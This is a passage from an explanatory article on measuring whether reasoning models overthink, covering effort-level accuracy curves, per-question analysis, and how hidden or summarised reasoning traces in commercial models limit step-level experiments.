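Testers can run a model on the same questions at several effort levels and plot its accuracy against the tokens it used. Differences in question difficulty then can't distort the result the way they do when researchers compare long and short traces from one setting.

An accuracy curve averages over all the questions, so it shows only the net change between effort levels. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right at low effort and 850 at high effort. High effort may have corrected 50 wrong answers and spoiled none, or corrected 120 and spoiled 70. Both cases produce the same curve, but the second would involve a lot of harmful overthinking. Telling them apart requires results for each question, with several attempts at each effort level, because a model's answers vary even at the same setting.

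The average also depends on the mix of questions, since longer reasoning helps on some tasks and hurts on others. A developer choosing a default needs a mix that resembles what users ask.

A curve can't show which steps mattered in any one trace, partly because the model writes a new trace at each effort level rather than shortening the high-effort one. In the pen example, a model at low effort might calculate a price per pen and multiply it by 18, a method that its longer trace uses only as a check in step 4.

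Equal accuracy at both levels is a good reason to choose low effort, but it doesn't show that the extra steps had no effect. In the high-effort run, step 6 may have kept the model from answering £36, which relies on a reading that may never come up at low effort.

If accuracy instead rises from low to high effort, it is just as hard to tell which steps helped. The useful part of the longer traces could be a better plan at the start, a check near the end or a search that the model skipped at low effort. Finding out would require the deletion, truncation and resampling tests described earlier, which need the trace itself.

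### Hidden and summarised traces

Outsiders can't see the full reasoning traces of many commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed its full reasoning, but Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4. Anthropic now states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Its newest models return no reasoning text by default, and users have to request a summary. A different model writes the summaries, and users pay for the full trace whether or not they request one. OpenAI and Google also hide their models' reasoning and offer summaries on request.

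Anthropic writes that summaries of reasoning prevent misuse. OpenAI describes some of its restrictions on reusing reasoning as safeguards against distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the output.

A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor guide to how much of the trace was unneeded. A summary of the pen trace might keep the calculation of £12 and the rejection of £36 but drop steps 7 to 10 because they only repeat the answer, so a count of unneeded steps in the summary would miss most of them. The position of an answer in a summary also doesn't show how many tokens the model had written when it first reached that answer.

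These companies report how many reasoning tokens a response used, so outside testers can measure total length and accuracy. But testers can't locate the first answer in the reasoning, force a reply after a chosen step or delete a step. Editing the trace and sending it back doesn't work either. Anthropic sends users an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which they return with their next message. When the visible text is missing, the server rebuilds the original from that copy and ignores any text the user puts in its place. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI discards earlier reasoning if a user has edited the text that came before it.

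That is why almost all experiments on individual steps use models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3 and the distilled models. Many of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and most have no effort levels, so the results may not carry over to current commercial models. A model that adjusts its reasoning to each question may write much less after its first answer.

DeepSeek's newer models offer a way to test this. DeepSeek returns the whole trace, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro can be run independently with vLLM at high and max effort. A researcher could collect traces for the same questions at both levels, force an answer after each step and compare the shortest sufficient prefixes. If the max-effort traces were longer but their sufficient prefixes were not, the extra effort would mostly have added text after the model could already answer. If the prefixes were also longer,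 the model would have reasoned for longer before it could answer, but the comparison would not show which of those steps were necessary.
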